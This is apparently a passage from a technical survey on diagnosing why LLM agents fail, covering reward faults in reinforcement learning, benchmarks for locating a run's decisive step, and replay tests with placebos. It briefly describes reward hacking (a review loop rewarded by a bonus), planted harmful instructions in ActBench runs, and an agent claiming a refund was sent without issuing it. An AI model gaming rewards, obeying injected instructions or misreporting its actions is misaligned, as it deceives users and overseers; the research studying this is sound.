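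Another comparison shows that mutual information and success don't always rise together. Ordinary training on Sokoban gave a success rate of 12.9% and a mutual information of 0.83. Training on only the most variable puzzles raised both, to 23.6% and 1.80. But training on all the puzzles, using only the best and worst runs of each, raised success to 16.8% while mutual information fell to 0.20. A model can therefore improve at a task while its reasoning becomes less specific to the input. Conversely, an agent that copies the customer's name into a stock sentence would pass the matching test without being any better at its task.

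Choosing tasks by the variation in their rewards raised the average score for every model and training method in the study, but not the score on every task. It lowered success on the frozen lake from 70.9% to 67.9% with GRPO. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers made the lake so slippery that luck determined the outcome of most runs, because variation in rewards then carries little information about what the agent did well.

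### Evidence from training that separates the faults

The most useful evidence is a plot of the training reward alongside an independent measure of success on the same tasks. If the reward rises while success falls, the reward is reinforcing something other than success. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises developers who see this pattern to check the components of the reward first. The evaluation of success needs enough samples to be reliable. In another of Verma's experiments, the ranking of the models changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

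| Evidence | Misspecified reward | Credit to the wrong steps | Too little variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Reward rises while success falls | Reward and success agree, but both may decline | The spread within tasks narrows, often before the average falls |
| Saved runs | A corrected reward ranks the runs differently | The ranking is right, but useful kinds of step receive negative credit | Most runs of a task have almost the same score |
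| Retraining | A corrected reward removes the habit | A new way of dividing the same reward removes it | Tasks with more varied rewards remove it |

Developers can quickly check a suspect bonus without new training by rescoring saved runs with the bonus removed. In the slide-making case, the review loop's score would drop from 0.35 to 0, the same score as a run that did nothing. If the runs still rank in the same order, developers can then calculate each token's advantage and add up the credit for each kind of step, as in the tool-token example.

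Checkpoints help to establish which change came first, which matters because one fault can produce the signs of another. Once an agent repeats the same harmless call on every run, its rewards hardly vary, whatever started the habit. The slide-making agent was already stuck in its loop at step 300. The gap between its highest and lowest recorded rewards was about 0.69 in both the 50 steps before that point and the 50 steps after it, and narrowed to 0.38 only after step 350. The loop therefore probably caused the loss of variation. Testing the original model is just as important, because a habit it already had cannot have come from the reward.

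Retraining with a single change gives the strongest evidence, if developers repeat it often enough to rule out chance. Hu and colleagues changed only the reward in their comparisons, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* changed how credit was divided.

Some collapses have none of these three causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models trained on tool-use tasks. The performance of one suddenly dropped to almost zero because it had begun to write the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn. Training had made these formatting tokens far too likely. The model still performed relatively well when tested with a different tool-call format, so it had kept much of its ability to use tools. Training on correct examples before reinforcement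 learning prevented the collapse in this model. Developers can therefore read the raw output and try another format before they redesign a reward.

### What outsiders can infer

Someone who only uses a finished agent cannot see its rewards, saved runs or checkpoints. They can still run it repeatedly to establish that it has a habit, then run it with different instructions and in another harness to see whether the habit persists. If it does, the cause is probably in the model.

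Outsiders can also change what the tools return and see whether the answer changes. This can show that an agent ignores its evidence, but not why. The reward may have given equal credit to remembered answers, or the model may never have learned to read long documents. If the model's parameters are public, anyone can run the matching test from *RAGEN-2*. With a closed model, outsiders could try to match pieces of its reasoning to the tasks that produced them, but only if the developer makes that reasoning visible.

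Each training fault should produce particular behaviour. A bonus for every call should lead to extra calls after the task is finished. Negative credit for retries should make an agent give up too soon after a tool error. Template collapse should produce the same reasoning for very different requests. These behaviours can have other causes, so seeing one only suggests a problem with the reward.

Some developers publish versions of a model from both before and after reinforcement learning. If the habit appears only in the later version, that stage of training probably introduced it. But the comparison cannot show whether the cause was the reward, the way it was divided, or the choice of training tasks, because all three were introduced at the same stage.

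## Finding the decisive step by reading the record

Anyone with the trajectory of a failed run can read it to look for the step where the run went wrong, even without access to the model or its training. Doing this by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours annotating the 170 runs behind AgentRx, and many of the runs contained several errors. They marked 295 errors in the 44 Magentic-One runs, including 22 in a single run. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read the record and identify the one step that decided the outcome, although they do not all define that step the same way.

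### Three definitions applied to one run

The usual definition of the decisive step is the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Who&When, the 2025 collection of 184 failures of multi-agent systems, follows this definition. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, state it formally. In simplified notation, take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the system continue. Let Z(t) be 1 if the new run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive step is then

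t* = min {t : Z(t) = 1}

In practice, Z(t) may be 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next because the continuation is partly random. Some runs have no decisive step. For example, a run may contain two unrelated errors, each enough to make it fail, and the agent may repeat the second after someone corrects the first.

Barke and colleagues look for the earliest error from which the agent does not recover. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, study agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They mark the earliest decision that establishes the failure, meaning that with that decision corrected, a competent agent could still have reached the right answer.

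One Magentic-One run shows how the definitions diverge. The system needed data from research papers in PDF format. At step 3, its web-browsing agent failed to access the documents, and at step 17 it failed to download one. The orchestrator then gave the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the file. At step 33, this agent tried to open a file at an invented location, and the run never recovered.

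| Definition | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that would change the outcome (Who&When) | 3 | With the documents in hand, the system would not have needed the later detour |
| Earliest error without recovery (AgentRx) | 33 | The system had already found another way to get the file |
| Decision that establishes the failure (SearchAuditor) | Probably 33 | An unsuccessful search does not count unless it sets the direction of the later work |

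The first two rows are the labels that annotators gave this run, and the third applies the guidelines of Liang and colleagues to it. Barke and colleagues consider step 3 a misdiagnosis because the system recovered from it. But step 3 could still be right under Who&When's definition, since correcting an early slip can prevent a later error even if the agent recovers from the slip. Only rerunning the system from step 3 would settle this. Step 33 is debatable too, because the agent did not recover from it but could have done so at step 34 by opening the downloaded file, which still existed.

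An annotator's choice of step can also depend on which fault they consider the main one. Suppose a search agent settles on an answer that fits half the clues, then reads a page that contradicts it and explains the contradiction away. An annotator who blames the hasty choice will mark the step where the agent settled on the answer, while one who blames the ignored contradiction will mark the later step. In Liang and colleagues' labels, the median failure from ignored conditions occurs 84% of the way through the run, compared with 40% for failures to look for the necessary evidence.

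### How a model searches the record

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole record and ask which step was decisive. A second is to show the model one more step at a time and stop when it first reports a decisive error. A third is to ask the model which half of the record contains the error, then repeat with that half until one step remains, so a record of 64 steps takes six questions.

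A model that reads the record step by step has to judge each error before reading what follows, so it may stop at one that the agent later repairs. In the Magentic-One run, a model that had read only as far as step 3 would not yet have seen the file-reading agent get the document. Halving the record can also fail, because an error in one half may be visible only through its effects in the other.

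AgentRx adds a set of checks before the model gives its verdict:

1. The software converts the record into a standard format.
2. A language model writes general rules from the tools' schemas and, if there is one, the company's policy.
3. At each step, it writes further rules from the task and the observations so far.
4. The software checks the rules and logs every violation with its step number and the evidence.
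5. A judge model receives the record, the log and a list of yes-or-no questions about each kind of failure, then chooses a step.

Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For example, the rule that the order number must match the complaint applies only when the agent calls the refund tool. A program can check this kind of rule, while a language model checks rules that involve the meaning of a message. The judge looks for the first violation that is enough to explain the failure, but it may depart from what the log records.

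The judge can pick the wrong step when the log records a consequence of the error instead of its cause. In another Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if a PDF had been downloaded when it had not. AgentRx picked step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request, instead of this error.

Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with the same judge without the log or the list of questions. With GPT-5 as the model, the exact matches with the human labels were:

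| Runs | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed set | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier work, an adapted Who&When method that did worse than the plain judge on some sets. The gains over the plain judge range from 2 to 13 percentage points. Even these somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the best version for each set, and that version varies. On Flash, the best version used the list of questions without the log. The Flash score is also high partly because the median run has only three steps, so a random guess would often be right.

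The rules helped most on the mixed set and on τ-bench, which has a written policy and structured tools. With o3 as the model, they raised accuracy on τ-bench from 29.1% to 34.2% but did not help on Magentic-One. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its rules at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge.

### Accuracy on long searches

Liang and colleagues tested all four methods, along with their own, SearchAuditor, on 1,243 failed searches by eight models. The records average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. In SearchAuditor, a model reads each record in three ways: as a whole, backwards from the conditions that the answer fails to meet, and forwards through the agent's decisions. The model then compares the three reports with the original messages and chooses the step it judges decisive.

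| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input tokens per run (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 38.3% | 28.8% | 32.1% | 69,000 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 859,000 |
| Halving | 39.0% | 29.1% | 32.8% | 203,000 |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 32.2% | 35.4% | 80,000 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 36.1% | 39.9% | 276,000 |

Reading step by step was the least accurate method with every model, even though with GPT-5.5 it used about 12 times as much input as reading the whole record at once. AgentRx was more accurate than the plain reading with two of the three models. AgentRx has less to check in open web searches than in a shop's database, because no schema defines a correct search.

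The annotators also marked a range of acceptable steps around each critical step, and these ranges averaged 4.3 messages. SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5 picked a step within the range in 58.7% of runs. A developer could therefore use its answer to decide where to start reading.

It is unclear how close to 100% any method could get. Only one person labelled each run, after Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested possible error regions, so there is no measure of how often a second annotator would choose the same step.

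### From Who&When to Who&When Pro

Who&When has two parts. The 126 algorithm-generated runs average about nine steps, and the 58 hand-crafted ones, which come from Magentic-One, are several times longer. In the original 2025 study, the best methods found the labelled step in about 25% of the algorithm-generated runs and 9% of the hand-crafted ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models:

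| Model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

These models do much better than those of 2025, but they still miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The differences between the models mean little, because the percentages correspond to test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. In the smaller set, the gap between 25.0% and 39.3% is four runs.

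Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. Qwen2.5-7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the algorithm-generated runs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's activations picked the right step in 47.6%. But the classifier learned from labelled runs, so it may also have learned where in a run the labelled step tends to be.

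*Who&When Pro* avoids human labels by creating failures on purpose. It replays the opening of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks, each with a known error step. However, an injected error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) provides some evidence of this, as it uses 1,750 of the multi-agent runs but leaves out the single-agent ones because methods already score close to the maximum on them. By contrast, no method found the exact step in half of Liang and colleagues' long single-agent searches, though the length of those searches may account for some of the difference.

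### How far position alone can go

A method can score well without diagnosing the failure if the labelled step is usually in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how large this effect can be. They collected failed runs on τ-bench, where a program can search the database for the decisive step.

The program first applies the correct actions to a fresh database to obtain the required final state. It then goes through the failed run, checking at each point whether those actions could still produce that state. If a change by the agent, such as a wrong refund, makes this impossible, the program labels that change the decisive step.

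If no such change exists, the failure is an omission, which means that the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. Naagarajan and Streif then label the point where it gave up. This is either the hand-off to a human or the last step at which the agent used a tool, so it nearly always falls at the end of the run. In three sets of runs where omissions were common, a rule that always named the last step beat every method they tested:

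| Failed runs | Always the last step | Most unusual internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail (110 runs) | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline (34 runs) | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline (39 runs) | 67% | 31% |

The rule's success provides little evidence about how agents fail, because most of these labels were assigned by convention. In a larger collection of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the retail tasks.

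Naagarajan and Streif then scored positional rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, which does well here because the runs are very short. The large advantage of the last step disappears in these 38 runs, but the interval around the best rule's score runs from 29% to 61%, so the sample is too small to show which methods find confirmed steps best.

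The low share of confirmed steps may not hold for agents other than Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs and often gave up. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 63.3% of GPT-4.1's failures on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and 87.4% of its failures on the telecommunications tasks. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, the share was 7.6% when replay tested whether the program would work after the official repair, but 52.4% when it tested only whether the repair could still be applied to the code.

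Some apparent errors by model judges were also disagreements about the definition of the decisive step. On the longer airline runs by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o usually chose one of the first two steps, presumably looking for an early cause, but the labelled step was near the end. Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step of an omission was the point where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones, but it still did worse than the rule on both.

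### Correcting for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that anyone can apply to a benchmark that publishes its labelled steps:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random guess, which has a 1/n chance of being right in a run of n steps.
2. Divide the runs at random into two halves, find the most accurate of the three rules on one half, and measure its accuracy on the other. Repeat this many times and average the results.
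3. Subtract that average from the accuracy of the method under test, and calculate how uncertain the difference is.
4. When testing several methods, adjust the significance threshold for the number of comparisons.

The result is the positional lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

A clearly positive lift shows that a method uses more than these positions, but a method with a negative lift may still use the content, as the judges that looked for an early cause show.

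With the correction, six of the 30 comparisons that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves showed a significant positive lift. All six involved models looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, where a step's position is a weak clue to the answer. None of the methods they ran on agent trajectories showed a significant positive lift.

Six of ten published results on Who&When passed after the correction was applied. The successful methods include CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the record, and AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures labelled by replay and error injection. RAFFLES and CORRECT are two other systems for locating errors.

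| Method | Algorithm-generated (best rule: 15.9%) | Hand-crafted (best rule: 12.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, passes | 27.6%, passes |
| CHIEF | Not in the comparison | 29.3%, passes |
| AgenTracer | 42.9%, passes | 20.7%, does not pass |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, passes | 17.2%, does not pass |
| Best result in the original study | 25.4%, does not pass | 8.6%, does not pass |

AgenTracer's 42.9% is its score when it also receives the correct answer to the task. Without the answer it scores 37.3%, which still passes.

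Another positional rule, always naming the second step, scores 26.0% on the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more than the best result in the original study. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above this, as do the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested, at 43% to 52%. The newer results are less certain on the hand-crafted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 out of 28, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 43%, which extends almost to the best positional rule's score.

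Liang and colleagues do not report how well a rule that picks a step by its position alone would do on their search failures, but one such rule can be scored from their statistics. The critical step is the final answer in 210 of the 1,243 runs, so always naming the final answer would score 16.9%, far below SearchAuditor's 36% to 45%. Another fixed position could score higher, but probably not by enough to explain SearchAuditor's result, because the labelled critical steps are spread over long runs.

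### Failures by omission

Many omissions are silent failures, in which the run misses its goal without an error message or crash. Someone has to notice such a failure before looking for its cause, and the record may not be enough to reveal it. Naagarajan and Streif showed Mistral-Small-24B 660 τ-bench runs and asked whether each had failed. It answered "yes" for 99% of them, including nearly all the successes. They also ranked the runs by the probability the model gave to "yes". A failed run ranked above a successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

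Ranking runs by how much the agent's internal activations differed from those in successful runs worked better, at 79%. The figure fell to 62% for failures in which no tool had reported an error. If 5% of an agent's runs fail and a detector of this quality wrongly flags one successful run in ten, three of every four runs it flags will have succeeded. Such a detector can help people decide which runs to review first, but the database remains the better evidence.

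Even after someone has confirmed an omission, there may be no single step to blame. Suppose the support agent completes the first seven steps of the late-order case correctly. The customer agrees to a refund of €16, and the agent writes that the money is on its way without calling the refund tool. The definitions lead to different answers:

- Correcting step 8, where the refund call should have been, would make the run succeed. If the conversation continued, a refund at step 9 or 10 would work just as well.
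- The replay test finds no decisive step, because the refund is still possible when the conversation ends.
- The convention of Naagarajan and Streif marks the last tool call, which is the correct calculation at step 6.

When an agent never looks for the evidence it needs, Liang and colleagues mark the decision that set the search on the wrong course, which is usually in the first half of the run. The τ-bench convention instead marks omissions at the end, so a method trained on one set of labels would misplace omissions in the other.

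Some omissions have a visible turning point. In one airline run, Llama 3.1 70B looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. It is reasonable to mark the transfer as the decisive step, because the agent stopped working on the request there, but the label does not explain why it stopped.

For other omissions, it is more informative to name the missing action and the period in which the agent could have taken it. In the late-order case, the missing action is the refund call, and the period runs from the customer's agreement to the end of the conversation. This description also suggests having the harness check, before the agent closes a conversation, that every refund the customer has agreed to is on record.

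When a run fails because of several independent errors that matter about equally, anyone building a benchmark that requires one decisive step per run has to label one of those errors as decisive or leave the run out. Liang and colleagues discarded such runs, along with others that were unsuitable for different reasons, and kept 1,243 of 1,674 failures. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to failures for which an annotator could identify one critical step. A developer's own failures will also include runs with several equally important errors, and a method that always returns a step number will return one for those runs too.

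## Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

Finding out whether a suspected step decided the outcome of a run requires changing that step and seeing whether the agent then succeeds. This is difficult because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt even without the change, and because it's hard to restore a run to its exact state partway through.

### Why a transcript cannot settle the cause

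In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should support the claim with an executed change. Their argument has five parts:

1. To say that a run failed because of something in its history is to say that it would have been likelier to succeed without it.
2. A finished transcript records only what happened with it.
3. Something that accompanies failures need not cause them.
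4. A causal claim therefore needs a comparison. Researchers restore the state the run had reached, change only what the explanation names, and let the same agent continue.
5. The comparison is only as good as the restoration, so researchers should measure how closely a restored run matches the original.

Most methods for finding the decisive step instead ask a model to guess what would have happened after a correction.

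Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate the third point with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contain planted harmful instructions. In 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify, the instruction had reached the agent in a response from an outside service. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had put the instruction there in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with service responses as with local files, but the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so these runs don't show whether the source of the instruction makes any difference.

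Pakhomov and Nijkamp would still accept a diagnosis made by reading the log if the reading method had been validated against executed changes on a representative set of failures. Some causal links also need no experiment. If the shop's refund tool always refunds the order number it receives, a call with 1038 refunded order 1038. Reading leaves doubt about the model's choices, such as whether the agent would have picked the right order if its context had been shorter.

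### Four ways to change a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four manipulations:

| Manipulation | Example in the late-order case | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Correct the agent's earlier statement that the complaint concerns order 1038 | The agent fails because it reads its own mistake |
| Same content, different source | Show the same statement as the work of an earlier agent | The agent trusts the statement because it appears as its own |
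| Inert history of equal length | Replace the agent's earlier text with harmless text of the same length | The agent fails because its context is long |
| Injected error | Put the wrong order number into a run that had the right one | An error of this kind is enough to cause the failure |

A test that replaces the agent's history with harmless text of the same length also needs a run with a short history for comparison. If the agent does equally badly with its real history and the harmless text, but better with the short history, length is the likely problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models played a repeated game of cooperation. Replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds, without changing its length, raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, so the record's content must have mattered.

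Injecting a fault into a successful run tests whether that fault can cause failure. In *VERSE*, which describes a system that tests its own changes to an agent's harness, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) inserted 15 kinds of fault into coding runs that had succeeded. Of 3,868 injections, 35.7% turned the success into a failure. The share ranged from 0.4% for cutting off part of the context to 99.2% for duplicating a loop of retries. These figures show which faults most often cause failure when they occur, but a fault that can cause failure did not necessarily cause the failure being diagnosed.

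Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the content of the errors causes the harm, developers can edit the history. If the source of the errors causes it, they can change how the harness labels earlier text. Neither remedy will help if the problem is the length of the context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment to compare the three effects at the same saved states but have not run it. They estimate that with 288 states and three runs of each version, the experiment could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points.

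### A repaired history in a damaged world

Suppose the support agent has already refunded order 1038. A researcher restores the run at step 9 and edits the history to show a refund on order 1041 instead, but the database still contains the wrong refund. The agent now has less reason to look for a mistake, so the edited history could lower its chance of success.

Let S(h, w) be the probability of success when the agent continues with history h in world w, and let h* and w* be the versions without the error. The edit measures

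S(h*, w) − S(h, w)

which is the effect of what the agent reads, given that the wrong refund has already happened. The effect of the whole error is

S(h*, w*) − S(h, w)

To measure that, researchers have to restore the run to a point before the error, or repair both the conversation history and the database. Repairing only the conversation can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In ChainSWE, for example, agents fixed fewer bugs when they inherited their own earlier changes to the files, and a conversation-only repair would have missed that effect.

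### Why a replay needs a placebo

An agent that fails once may succeed when run again. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks, all running the same model at temperature zero. Up to three complete reruns without guidance turned 6.9% of the failures into successes. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer first gave 4.3%, and adding feedback from a critic gave 3.7%. A developer who tested only the critic might have credited it with the successes, even though plain reruns produced more of them.

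Reruns also broke successful runs. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successes three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

A rerun can succeed without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system never obtained the weather records. On a rerun, it answered 30% and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

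A placebo replay measures how often the agent recovers without the proposed correction. It restores the run at the same step as the real test, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue.

### Replacing one action in ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this comparison to score diagnoses by 13 models. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds and stock. A model received the complete record of a failed run and had to name one step and one replacement action. The test then went as follows:

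1. The software repeated all recorded actions before that step and checked that every observation matched the original exactly.
2. It executed the replacement action and added the result to the agent's context.
3. The same agent continued alone until it finished or ran out of steps. The researchers repeated this five times.
4. They ran five placebo replays from the same step, with the agent's original action.
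5. They subtracted the success rate of the placebo replays from that of the corrected ones.

If the original action at step t is aₜ, the replacement is a′, and Yⱼ is 1 when continuation j succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

with k = 5. In the late-order case, suppose the replacement at step 3 is to read order 1041. If the agent then succeeds in four of five continuations, and in one of five placebo replays, the score is 80% − 20% = +60 points.

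The software discards free-text fields, such as the reason for a refund, and shortens the text of e-mails so that the replacement action cannot pass advice to the agent. Otherwise, a model could write the rest of the solution into its one action.

One of the study's own cases is also about a late delivery. The agent had taken 44 steps, and the checker's only complaint was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

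| Correction | Models | Success after correction | Placebo success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Read a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Read another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

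Changing the refund did harm, which could not be seen from its raw success rate of zero alone. The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43, probably because the agent could write a new e-mail after step 42, whereas the placebo at step 43 resent the inadequate one.

Five continuations with the correction and five without are too few to diagnose a single run with confidence, and averages over many runs are more reliable. If the correction has no effect and five of the ten continuations succeed, the successes will still split four to one or more unevenly between the two groups about 21% of the time.

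### What the 62 failures showed

Canale and Soulis selected failures that the agent would rarely avoid by luck. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and succeed in at most one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 models, +51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study doesn't establish which model diagnoses best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and raising it for Claude Haiku 5.5 improved its score by 15.2 points.

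Even on these persistent failures, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time with the placebo, in which the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the original action. A diagnosis that changed nothing would therefore have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures if the placebo rate had not been subtracted. After the subtraction, the score was −0.6.

Always naming the last step did not work well either, although that rule had beaten many methods on labelled benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to act at the last one. It could still choose the action, so the 17.1-point loss came from restricting where it could act.

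Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some runs probably contained several independent mistakes, which one action could not undo. The average score was +13.4 where the checker found three or more kinds of wrong result, compared with +73.5 where the agent had omitted a refund and the e-mail about it, perhaps because issuing the refund led the agent to send the e-mail too.

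The agents were small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, only three of its 210 first attempts led to a repeated failure, and all three runs usually succeeded on replay. The test therefore works best on failures that recur. If an agent fails once in twenty runs, the placebo will usually succeed, so a correction can improve on it only slightly.

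### A successful repair need not mark the original cause

Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 may make the run succeed, and so may paying the right amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis accept both as repairs, and the score doesn't distinguish between them, although only the correction at step 5 addresses the origin of the mistake.

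Models can also rank differently by repair score than by the usual labels. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models named most often. That was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by repair. Canale and Soulis conclude that a study of why agents fail needs both repairs and labels of the cause.

A different test identifies the point at which the failure becomes hard to avoid. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps everything before a step and, unlike in the placebo, has the agent choose that step again many times. The agent also redoes every later step, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter because the agent gets another chance at a later decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still clearly improves the outcome. This step is the last good opportunity to rescue the run, and it may come long after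 the first error.

Testing one step at a time also overstates the combined effect of errors that cause failure only together. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. If the agent chooses again at one step while the other keeps its wrong action, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. The two steps tested separately therefore appear to account for 70 points each, or 140 in total, but choosing again at both lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

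The Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit, averages a step's effect over the possible orders of changing the steps. Changing the first step first lowers the failure rate by 70 points, and changing it second lowers the rate by 30 − 9 = 21 points. Its share is therefore (70 + 21) / 2 = 45.5 points, and the other step's share is the same. On a simulated case of this kind, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points. The software has passed such tests only on artificial examples with known causes.

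### Hypothesis, edit and rerun in DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it in a cycle. A model first divides a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, it proposes the step that went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The system restores the saved state, continues three times with the edit, and receives one of four verdicts:

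- **Validated:** at least two of the three continuations succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the edit and get more than 20% further through the task.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and at least two carry out the edit without getting that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agent did not follow the edited instruction.

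For failures of Magentic-One, the verdicts were:

| Tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened. The agent followed the instruction, and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

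A validated verdict is weaker evidence than a high score in ReplayRCA because only the score subtracts the effect of a placebo. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time without any edit, at least two of three continuations will succeed about 10% of the time. The model that writes the edit also sees the correct answer to the task, so its instruction may steer the agent towards that answer even if the diagnosis is wrong. A refuted verdict can also mislead, because the named step may have been a real error and a later error may have made the run fail again.

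DoVer has an advantage for systems that try several plans, because it can test an error in each attempt. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same failure. They also reviewed 29 of the human labels in Who&When and considered 14 uncertain. Nine of those runs contained several attempts, each with its own possible decisive step.

### Kinds of error are easier to read than steps

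*VERSE* also tested how well a model can diagnose a fault by reading a run, since the researchers had injected the faults and knew where they were. They showed a model 1,354 runs in which one injected fault had turned a success into a failure. The model's suggestions included the right kind of fault in 98.7% of runs, but it named the exact step in only 36.9%.

That contrast is partly due to the scoring. The model suggested 2.9 kinds of fault on average, and its first suggestion was right only 62.0% of the time. When a fault had removed something from the run, the model often named the next message, which counted as a miss. It came within one message of the fault in 57.3% of cases. Guessing would do far worse in a run of more than 100 messages, so reading the run does help show where to look.

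On 208 natural failures with human labels, the model's first choice from reading the run was a labelled step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether correcting the diagnosed steps repaired failed runs. They counted a repair only if it worked twice, which reduces the influence of luck but doesn't measure it, as a comparison with a placebo would. One edit turned 50.3% of 298 failed coding runs into successes, and up to five edits raised the share to 67.1%. The additional successes suggest that some runs had more than one fault.

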